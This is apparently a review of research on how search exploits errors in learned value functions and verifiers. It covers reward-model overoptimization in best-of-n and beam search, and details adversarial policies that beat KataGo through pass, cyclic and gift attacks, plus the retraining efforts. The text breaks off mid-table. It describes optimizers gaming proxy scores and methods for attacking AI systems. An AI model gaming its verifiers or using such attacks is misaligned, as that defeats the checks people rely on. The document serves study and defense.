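# How search exploits errors in learned value functions and verifiers: the evidence

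## How search uses a learned score, and what counts as exploiting its errors

Many AI systems reach an answer by search. They produce candidates (moves in a game, steps of a proof, whole solutions to a problem), score each one and keep the one that scores highest. When a candidate's real quality can't be computed quickly, engineers train a neural network to estimate it, and the search uses that estimate. Go engines have worked this way since the mid-2010s. Language models now do much the same when they write many solutions to a mathematics problem and return the one that a second model rates best.

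Such an estimate can be good on average and still be badly wrong in places. These errors matter because the system picks candidates for their high scores rather than at random, and a candidate can score high either because it is good or because the network overrates it. The more candidates the search considers, the more chances there are for an overrated one to score highest. Researchers describe this as search "exploiting" the score's errors, but picking the highest-scoring candidate is enough to cause it, even if nothing in the procedure aims at errors. How often this happens and how much damage it does vary a good deal between kinds of system.

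### Learned scores and what they stand in for

A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given position. The standard example comes from AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network takes in a board position and has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, which helps guide which moves to examine. The value head estimates the expected result as a single number, with a loss counting as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. AlphaZero learned both by playing against itself, and training moved the value estimate for each position towards the actual result of the game. The estimate should therefore be most reliable on positions like those that self-play produced.

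For written answers, the counterpart is a verifier, a program or model that scores a candidate for correctness. Some verifiers are exact, such as a program that checks a formal proof. Most questions have no such check, so search has to use a learned verifier. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score the finished answer, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain where a checker exists but don't identify which step went wrong. Step scores give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to game if they are badly specified.

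The meaning of a step score depends on how its training labels were made. Human annotators can mark each step right or wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a model writes several continuations from the partial solution and the step's label is the fraction that reach the known answer. A PRM trained on these labels is a value function. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained theirs this way and interpreted its outputs as estimates of the future reward if the base model continued from that step. These labels can differ from a step's correctness, because a correct step may not lead to the answer and later steps may repair an incorrect one.

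The learned number, whatever its form, is a proxy score. The true score is the quality it is meant to track, such as winning the game or being correct, and the search has no access to it. Researchers need both scores to study the problem, which is expensive when the true score comes from human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using one large reward model to provide the true score and training smaller reward models on its labels.

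### Where each procedure consults the score

Best-of-n is the simplest procedure. A language model writes n complete answers independently, a verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the verifier is an outcome reward model. The scores don't affect how the answers are written, so a scoring error can change which answer is selected but can't remove a correct answer from the n. A process reward model (PRM) can also be the verifier if its step scores are combined into one score per answer. Snell and colleagues used the last step's score, whereas earlier work had used the product or the minimum of the step scores. They also added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so a single overrated solution must outscore the combined total of any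 group that agrees on a different answer.

Beam search uses the score at every step. In the version that Snell and colleagues ran, with a budget of 16 and a beam width of four, the model writes 16 candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four. The model then writes four possible next steps for each of those, which makes 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A ten-step solution therefore involves about 160 scores and ten rounds of selection, compared with 16 scores and one round for best-of-n on the same budget. The scores now determine which partial solutions the model continues. If the PRM overrates a step, the rest of the budget goes toward continuing it, and if the PRM ranks every sound partial solution below the cut, the search cannot recover them. A variant called lookahead search writes up to k further steps before scoring,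 which is meant to make the score better informed but takes k+1 times as much computation. Snell and colleagues treat it as a simplified form of Monte Carlo tree search.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the procedure behind AlphaZero and behind KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine. The account here follows the review of the algorithm by Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The engine grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, starting from the current position. Each round walks down the tree, and at a position x where the engine itself is to move it takes the child c with the largest value of

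$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over everything examined so far below c, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for that move, S counts the positions in a subtree, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average estimates, and the second favours moves that the policy head rates as likely but the search has hardly tried. When it is the opponent's turn, the walk takes the child with the smallest value of $\bar V(c)$ minus the second term. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the value head evaluates it, and the search updates the averages above it. At the end, the engine chooses its move according to how many positions it examined below each option, not by the highest single estimate. The number of positions examined before a move, usually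 called visits, measures how much the engine searches.

Averaging gives MCTS some protection, because one overrated position among thousands barely moves $\bar V$. But if the value head overrates a whole family of related positions, the errors don't average out, and the high average keeps leading the search back to that family. Underrated positions can also make the engine avoid a good line, because the search models the opponent as choosing whatever the value head rates as bad for the engine. Only finished games are free of these errors, since the rules supply the true result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves play as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

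### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a verifier scores every correct answer 0.9. Another 49% of the answers are wrong and score 0.1. The remaining 1% are also wrong but have some feature that makes the verifier score them 0.99.

On the usual measures this verifier is excellent. It ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 98% of the time, and its average score is 0.51, against a true success rate of 0.50. When best-of-n selects by this score, the chosen answer is right when the sample contains no answer scored 0.99 and at least one right answer, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.49^n$.

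| Answers sampled (n) | Chosen answer is right | Average score of chosen answer | Sample contains a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 50% |
| 6 | 93% | 0.89 | 98% |
| 30 | 74% | 0.92 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.96 | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 2% | 0.99 | over 99.9% |

Accuracy peaks at six samples. By 69 it has fallen back to the model's initial 50%, and at 400 the system is almost always wrong, even though the verifier scores its chosen answer as almost certainly correct. The last column shows coverage, which is the chance that at least one sampled answer is correct or, over a set of problems, the share with at least one correct sample. A correct answer is nearly always among the samples, but the verifier scores a wrong one higher.

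Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the highest-scoring candidates, which are the ones best-of-n returns. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that at n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, and that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores stays largely hidden until n approaches 1/δ. For the verifier above, that means n of about 100, although losses begin sooner (at n = 6 the overrated answers already cause a loss of nearly six points). *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. That condition doesn't determine what happens at large n, which depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate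 among the highest scores.

A less accurate verifier can be safer. Suppose a second verifier never overrates a wrong answer but gives a fifth of the right ones a score of 0.05, below the 0.1 it gives wrong answers. It ranks only 80% of pairs correctly, yet best-of-n with this verifier reaches 95% at n = 6 and approaches 100% as n grows, because underrating some right answers does no harm when the sample contains others. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n at any n. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these cases, and the 1% used here is invented. When Gui and colleagues looked for failures of this type in real pools of answers, they found few, all of them in code generation.

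### Falling, falling behind and levelling off

The literature reports several different things under headings like "reward hacking" or "scaling flaws", and they need keeping apart.

Search can overestimate the value of the option it picks without having picked badly. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their example, reproduced in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options, each worth zero, and an unbiased but noisy estimate of each with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Whoever picks that option will be disappointed, but has lost nothing by choosing it, since the other options are worth the same. Gao and colleagues make a related point about reward models. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are both normally distributed,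 then the true score still rises whenever the proxy does, but by less.

Overoptimization in the strict sense occurs when search keeps raising the proxy score but the true score starts to fall, as it does in the table after n = 6. Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape for best-of-n, and Snell and colleagues saw beam search lose accuracy on easy problems as its budget grew. Establishing a decline requires comparing a search with a smaller version of itself and finding that the smaller one does better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes one way a decline can happen, called extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leaves the range where proxy and goal were correlated and enters a region that behaves quite differently.

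Falling behind unguided sampling is weaker evidence of exploitation, because search may still be improving. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with drawing more independent solutions, and counted a problem as solved if any final solution was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, search guided by a PRM led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about five points. Search was still improving, but sampling improved faster because it never discards a promising start. The result does show that the verifier discarded sound partial solutions, which Yu and colleagues found caused most failures in one of their guided searches, but it does not show that more search made anything worse. The measure also favors sampling,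 because a user who draws 32 solutions still has to work out which one is right.

Sometimes gains level off instead of reversing. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, while selection by reward model or majority vote stopped improving after several hundred. Majority voting uses no learned score, so a plateau alone is poor evidence that search has exploited one. An imperfect verifier can also produce a plateau. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that if a verifier can only accept or reject, best-of-n accuracy settles at the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. In the worked example, accepting every answer that scores above 0.5 lets through the same 1% of wrong answers, but they no longer outrank the right ones, so accuracy climbs to 98% and stays there. The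 collapse at n = 400 therefore came from how the top-scoring answers were ranked and had little to do with the number of mistakes.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) draws a similar distinction, modelling a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only what it calls a very weak Goodhart's law. If the errors have a heavy enough tail, higher values of the measure go with worse results among its highest values.

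### Who is doing the searching

In every case so far, a system maximizes the score from an evaluator that its designers gave it to guide its search. The evaluator may be a separate network, such as a PRM attached to a language model, or the searching system may supply the score itself. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), for instance, language models guided a beam search by their own perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. A score that comes from the searching system itself, with no outside check on each candidate, is an internal score. With either kind of evaluator, the search selects for high scores and picks up errors only as a by-product. An overrated candidate does harm if the system happens to generate it and it then outscores the good candidates.

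An outside optimizer can instead search for inputs on which a fixed evaluator fails. The attacks on Go engines are the leading example. Wang and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, a player built only to beat one particular opponent, against KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It had to win by legal moves, and KataGo did not adapt. Training rewarded the adversary for KataGo's defeats, which selected directly for KataGo's mistakes. The adversary beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lost to human amateurs.

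KataGo was also searching in those games, but as a defence, because reading further ahead gives an engine a chance to detect that its value estimate is wrong. A successful attack therefore proves that serious errors exist and that a determined opponent can steer play into them. It doesn't measure how often the engine's own search would run into such errors without an opponent steering it there.

Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model falls between the two. The policy being trained is a separate optimizer that can move far from its starting point, because each update builds on the last. Best-of-n, as Gao and colleagues note, searches close to the original model. But reinforcement learning, like best-of-n, aims for high scores rather than for making the evaluator fail.

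## Attack experiments: opponents trained to beat a fixed Go engine

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be hard to beat. It was the strongest publicly available Go engine and had been trained for more than 15,000 V100 GPU-days. It had learned by playing against itself, so any weakness that was easy to find should have made it lose games during training. By their estimates, the network they attacked played like a weak professional without search, when it chose moves directly from its policy head. At about 128 visits per move, it was stronger than the best human players.

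Wang and colleagues looked for a rock-paper-scissors pattern, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. A high win rate alone would not reveal an error in KataGo's value function, since a stronger Go player would win too. The researchers also tracked how much computation they used, because anyone can beat an engine by training a similar one for longer.

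### Training against a frozen engine

The adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of games against copies of itself. It trained only on the positions where it was to move, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Its network started with random weights and was small, using about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed to evaluate a position.

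Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. Ordinary MCTS predicts the opponent's replies with the searcher's own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of the searcher. Against KataGo, it would undervalue traps because it would assume sound replies. Their adversarial MCTS takes the replies from KataGo instead. When the adversary is to move, the search follows the ordinary MCTS rule, except that the averages and counts skip unfinished positions where KataGo is to move. When KataGo is to move, the search samples a move from KataGo's policy head. A trap therefore gets a high average if KataGo's policy tends to choose the mistaken reply, however badly the trap would work against other opponents.

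This version assumes KataGo plays without search, so it underestimates KataGo when KataGo does search. A recursive version corrects this by running KataGo's whole search at every KataGo turn in the tree, which multiplies the compute by KataGo's visit count. Wang and colleagues used the non-recursive version for nearly all their results, usually with 600 visits per move for the adversary.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to a strong engine, so it has few wins to learn from. KataGo's training code helps a little because it also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point of the board, and the network can learn these from lost games. A curriculum helped more. For the stronger of the two attacks, it had 28 stages, starting with an early, weak KataGo network that did not search. The adversary moved on to a later network once it won more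 than half its games. After it had caught up with the strongest network, the stages raised KataGo's search from two visits per move to 131,072, and the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It took under 2% as many games, but the later games required more computation because the attackers had to run KataGo's heavy search in them. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

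### The pass attack and computer scoring

The first adversary took much less compute to train, at 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its method depends on how a game of Go ends.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Human players then agree which remaining stones are doomed and remove them before counting. Computer games use mechanical rules, known as Tromp-Taylor, under which an empty area belongs to a player only if it borders none of the opponent's stones. The variant in these experiments first removes stones that an algorithm can prove are doomed, but leaves any stone with a theoretical chance of survival.

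The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo dominate the rest of the board, and leaves a few stray stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them but passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Because the stray stones are still on the board, KataGo gets no points for the territory around them, while the adversary scores its corner and wins.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move from losing by 86. The positions were not inherently hard to judge, since the adversary's own value head predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo misjudged these positions because they were so unlike its self-play games.

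The attack exposed a real error in KataGo's value function, although KataGo would have won these games under human rules. Some observers suggested that it was passing the way a polite human would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that its training had included these scoring rules at least as often as any other set. KataGo therefore misjudged the game it was trained and configured to play. The attack still deserves little weight, because a small amount of search defeats it. The adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo had eight visits. The recursive version won 88% of games at eight visits but only 8% at 16, and neither version could beat KataGo at 32. A hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result also ended the losses.

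### The cyclic attack, move by move

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with that rule in place, and the new adversary learned to exploit a different weakness, unrelated to scoring.

Stones of one color that touch along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the entire group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Much of the skill in Go is judging, many moves ahead, whether a group will reach safety before it runs out of liberties.

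The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that loops around and joins up with itself, and then surrounds the loop and captures it. An expert on the team annotated a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

- By move 10, White has played several poor moves and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances is over 90%. A strong human would also rather be Black.
- At move 20, White starts a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. Elsewhere White stays near the edges, and KataGo takes control of the center.
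- At move 74, White begins to use its dead stones. Black's stones encircle them, and over the next hundred or so moves White slowly encircles Black's stones in turn. KataGo leaves many of these moves unanswered.
- Until move 189, Black can still rescue the loop with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might find it. KataGo does not, and after move 189 the group cannot escape.
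- The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black has no way back.

The attack tends to succeed or fail completely. In the game records on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary usually wins by more than 100 points. When it loses, the margin is just as large because it has given up most of the board to set the trap.

KataGo doesn't defend because it overestimates its chance of winning. Its estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed shortly before the capture, often just one move before. In samples of lost games, the last chance to save the group came on average six to eight moves before the capture, so the estimate fell too late. In some games it swung wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

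When every candidate move has an estimate above 99%, the search has almost no basis for preferring the one that saves the group. Averaging the estimates doesn't help, because nearly every position searched still contains the loop. The value function's error hides the need for a good move more than it makes any particular bad move look attractive.

### What more search did for KataGo

Against KataGo without the passing rule, the final cyclic adversary had these results:

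| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results were similar with the passing rule in place, at 100% without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. The two bottom rows are imprecise because each covers only 50 games. Their 95% intervals run from about 69% to 91% and from about 58% to 84%, so the drop between them could be chance, though the drop from 97.3% could not. Wang and colleagues also ran KataGo's search on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games at ten million visits. This tends to weaken play at a given number of visits, so the 72% may be a little too high. Even so, KataGo lost most of its games at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

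The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if KataGo's judgement doesn't improve. The adversary predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. Heavy search also takes KataGo further from the play that the adversary trained on, and it may lead KataGo to build fewer loops. A test confirmed the first effect. An older version of the adversary won every game when it used the recursive search, which predicts KataGo's moves properly, but lost some when it used the version that ignores KataGo's search.

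To avoid this problem, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more search in those positions. It ranked a winning move first in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. The traps were already set in these positions, so a tendency to avoid loops can't explain the improvement. The improvement probably comes from longer searches reaching the capture, after which the loop is off the board and the value head evaluates the position correctly.

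Those ten games came from an older adversary, whose curriculum had stopped at 256 visits. The final adversary's traps were deeper. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the older adversary's wins. KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in the final adversary's wins, up from 6.4 in the older adversary's (p = 0.014). They also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five.

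The adversary's own search mattered much less. Its win rate was highest with 128 to 600 visits and didn't improve with more. Its network had already learned how to exploit KataGo during training. The early training history fits this. After about 220 million steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, many of them not loops, but it almost never won when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The cyclic attack took over at around 270 million steps. The adversary started to win consistently against KataGo with search only near 500 million steps, when the traps had become deep enough.

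The adversary's training found the blind spot, and KataGo's search reduced the resulting losses but did not eliminate them. Overall, KataGo lost less often as it searched more. Overoptimization would have the opposite effect, so the Go attacks are not an example of it. They do show that even a very large search can fail to correct the value function it relies on if the error covers a whole family of positions and proving the error requires looking too many moves ahead.

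### Where the misjudgement comes from

David Wu, who created KataGo, has offered an explanation, most fully in the comments on the February 2023 blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly receives information from its immediate neighbors. An easy way for such a network to count a group's liberties is for each stone to pass a running total to the next. This works for a group with branches, but in a loop the totals can circulate, so that the network counts the same liberties several times and a group on the verge of capture looks very safe. Wu estimated that large loops that aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, too few to push the network toward a more complicated method.

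This is probably not the full explanation, according to the blog post, because KataGo handles other problems where liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that the evaluation becomes correct if one edits the position to break the loop but leaves those other features unchanged. He was over 70% confident in the general idea.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with the loop complete in one and broken in the other. The change didn't affect the best move, which side was ahead or which groups would live, yet KataGo's evaluations of the two positions could differ dramatically. Early layers processed both positions similarly, but at layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out when the team compared KataGo with a later version that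 Wu had trained on cyclic positions. The difference was fainter when the loop was alive anyway, and it disappeared when the loop was broken in both positions. This is good evidence that the network represents loops differently from other groups, but the researchers didn't alter the channels to test whether this removed the error. They note that the root cause may lie in earlier layers.

### Other engines and human players

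Wang and colleagues also played the cyclic adversary against two other strong engines without further training. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either engine, and the adversary was handicapped because its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's. Both engines seem to have the same flaw as KataGo. Wu tested them and a third engine, MiniGo, by hand and reported that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups.

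Human players had more success. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help. On the online server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and even won after giving the KGS bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack on several engines, including ELF OpenGo and the Chinese program FineArt. The attack therefore does not depend on a precise sequence of moves, and people can understand and adapt it.

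The adversary is a poor player. A Go novice on the team beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the pass adversary even more easily. When Wang and colleagues put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. These results complete the rock-paper-scissors pattern the team was looking for, in which the adversary beats the engine, the engine beats the novice, and the novice beats the adversary.

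The blog post argues from these results that no engine should be called superhuman at Go, because people can beat the strongest ones. It holds that the source of the winning idea doesn't matter, since chess players also prepare with computers. A commenter objected that the humans are carrying out a plan that took about a tenth as much compute to discover as KataGo took to train. Both points seem right, and the disagreement is mostly about what "superhuman" means. KataGo is far better than any human who doesn't know the attack, but it loses to some who do. A single rating can't represent both facts, and the estimates that put KataGo above all humans depend on ranking playing strength on one scale. The more useful lesson is that heavy use of KataGo gave little warning of its weaknesses. It had been public since 2019, and many strong players used it for analysis, but Wang and colleagues know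 of nobody who had exploited either weakness before.

A second group attacked a different engine at about the same time. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues used a standard measure from game theory: a strategy's exploitability is how much an ideal opponent would gain against it, compared with the result under perfect play by both sides. Nobody can compute this for Go, but once one player's strategy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary learning problem, and any opponent trained on that problem gives a lower bound. Timbers and colleagues trained theirs with a tree search that uses the fixed player's own policy to choose that player's moves. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero without search, and 65% when the replica had 800 visits. The replica was weaker than KataGo with search; Wang and colleagues place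 it somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. It is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether it misjudges loops in the same way. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the problem is a quirk of KataGo's code, and search again reduced the losses without ending them.

These attacks only set a lower bound on how exploitable an engine is, so a failed attack would be weak evidence that the engine is robust. An engine that beats one adversary may lose to another that was trained longer or that models the engine's search better.

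### Is Go a special case?

Wang and colleagues accept that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable. If Wu is right, the cyclic flaw depends on convolutional networks and on a game where the shape of a group matters, so there's no reason to expect the same flaw elsewhere. But other systems might develop flaws in the same way. The Go network learned a shortcut that worked in nearly all of its training games, and nothing in those games penalized the rare failures.

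Some evidence comes from other games, but none is as strong. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams of humans and chess programs, points to collections of chess problems that people can solve by reasoning but that defeat superhuman programs. Wang and colleagues constructed a similar Go position by hand. Black can always win by answering each threat in the obvious way, but when KataGo plays itself from this position, it loses 40% of the time as Black. Such positions prove that the errors exist, but because people built them for this purpose, they don't show that an opponent could force such a position in a real game.

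Timbers and colleagues trained attackers that worked in several games. In games small enough to compute the ideal opponent exactly, their method came close to that opponent, which suggests that it doesn't depend on anything specific to Go. In a computer card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents that were closely matched when they played each other, and found them 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. It attributes the difference to search. As in the Go results, ordinary matches did not reveal the gap, and search made an agent harder to exploit. However, the experiment used only one training run per defending agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

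Search can correct errors much better than it did for KataGo when they lie outside the value function. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied chess puzzles in which the Leela engine's network has the right move in its second-to-last layer but drops it in the last one, which sets the policy. Given enough search, the engine found these moves again. In 99.5% of the puzzles, the right move had the highest value at the root of the search tree, so search only had to overcome a poor initial policy. In KataGo's cyclic positions, the values were wrong too, and more search mostly produced more wrong values until it reached the capture.

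## Repair experiments: what retraining and redesigning Go engines showed

Researchers have offered three explanations for the cyclic blind spot, and each implies a different outcome for attempts to repair it. If loops are too rare in the games an engine plays against itself, adding more of them to training should help. If convolutional networks evaluate groups by a local rule that breaks down on loops, as David Wu suspects, a different kind of network should do better. If the problem comes from how neural networks learn in general, neither change will be enough.

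Wu tried the first repair on KataGo itself, starting in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair, tried a more intensive version of it, and then replaced the convolutional network. They judged each repair by training new adversaries against the repaired engine with Wang and colleagues' method, because an engine that beats an old adversary may have learned to beat only that one.

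### KataGo's own retraining

Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play training games have started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other loops that KataGo misjudged.

Retraining worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo was beating it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search, according to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The older network had lost every game under the same conditions, so retraining had improved the network itself. But Wang and colleagues then continued training the adversary, this time against the retrained network, and it again won, taking 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

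Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on cyclic positions. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, which they interpret as a sign that retraining had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days fine-tuning another adversary. It built a larger, more oblong loop and beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It also won 35% of games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network. The adversary trained specifically against that network had won fewer, despite almost four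 times as much fine-tuning, so the December network was more vulnerable than the first attack had suggested.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found one new weakness that did not involve loops. To encourage variety, they started an adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had discovered the cyclic attack. After training, the new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

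The adversary gets KataGo to give away two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture a stone back, but the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's "superko" rule forbids. One of the adversary's groups that had looked dead then survives, and KataGo loses. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. When Wu checked older networks, they misjudged the same positions, so the retraining on loops probably did not create this weakness.

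Search corrected this error much more easily than the cyclic one. The gift attack's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits, because the bad consequences follow within a few moves and a modest search reaches them. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. When Kellin Pelrine tried to reproduce the attacks by hand, the gift attack worked against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. With the larger loops, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

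Wu also added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, and the May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to the gift adversary at 512 visits. This result shows only that KataGo can now beat the adversary that supplied the positions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's retraining used few loop positions, partly because Wu did not want to weaken its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues accepted a larger loss of ordinary strength. They started with the network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and trained it against the original adversary until its results stopped improving. Then they trained the adversary against the improved engine and repeated this cycle nine times. While the engine was training, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were self-play. The final engine was still far above human level, but it lost 66% of its games against the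 network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

Within each round, the engine soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating earlier adversaries. However, its win rate rarely reached 100%, even against opponents whose general play was very weak.

Tseng and colleagues trained the ninth adversary against the final engine, which was not retrained afterwards. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like the other eight, it captured loops. The attacks differed mainly in the group that the adversary builds inside the loop, which was very large in the second round, small in the middle rounds and a compact diamond in the ninth. A human who knew how to beat one version of the attack would almost certainly beat them all, according to Tseng and colleagues, but the engine had to learn each one separately.

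The ninth adversary beat every engine in the series, even at high visit counts. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the engines they trained on, probably because they had got stuck on poor versions of the attack rather than because the defense was starting to work.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from outside the series, starting from the same early version as the gift attacker and training only against the final engine. It too ended up capturing loops, by exploiting a common shape called a bamboo joint, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The connection is normally secure because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays at the other. This adversary leads the engine to build a loop with several bamboo joints, surrounds the loop, and then threatens to cut one of the joints. The engine makes the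 routine connecting move, which uses up a liberty the loop needs, and the adversary captures the whole loop. The engine could have saved the loop by capturing any of several exposed enemy stones.

This adversary won 81% of games when the engine used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another, trained starting from the original cyclic adversary, won 91% and 5%. Both used 600 visits, but they still won more than half their games against the engine at 512 visits when they used only 64, so their wins did not depend on searching more than the engine. The original adversary's success had spread quickly from low visits to high ones, while the training of these two stalled, so the defense had made the engine harder to attack at high visits. Weaknesses remained there, since the ninth adversary won 42% of its games, but the two new adversaries failed to find them.

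### Why known attacks were cheap to fix

The table shows how much computation each attacker used, as a share of the total used to train the engine it attacked. Each attacker's computation includes any training it inherited from earlier adversaries.

| Repaired engine | Attacker | Attacker's win rate, by engine's visits | Attack compute as share of engine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 13% |
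| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
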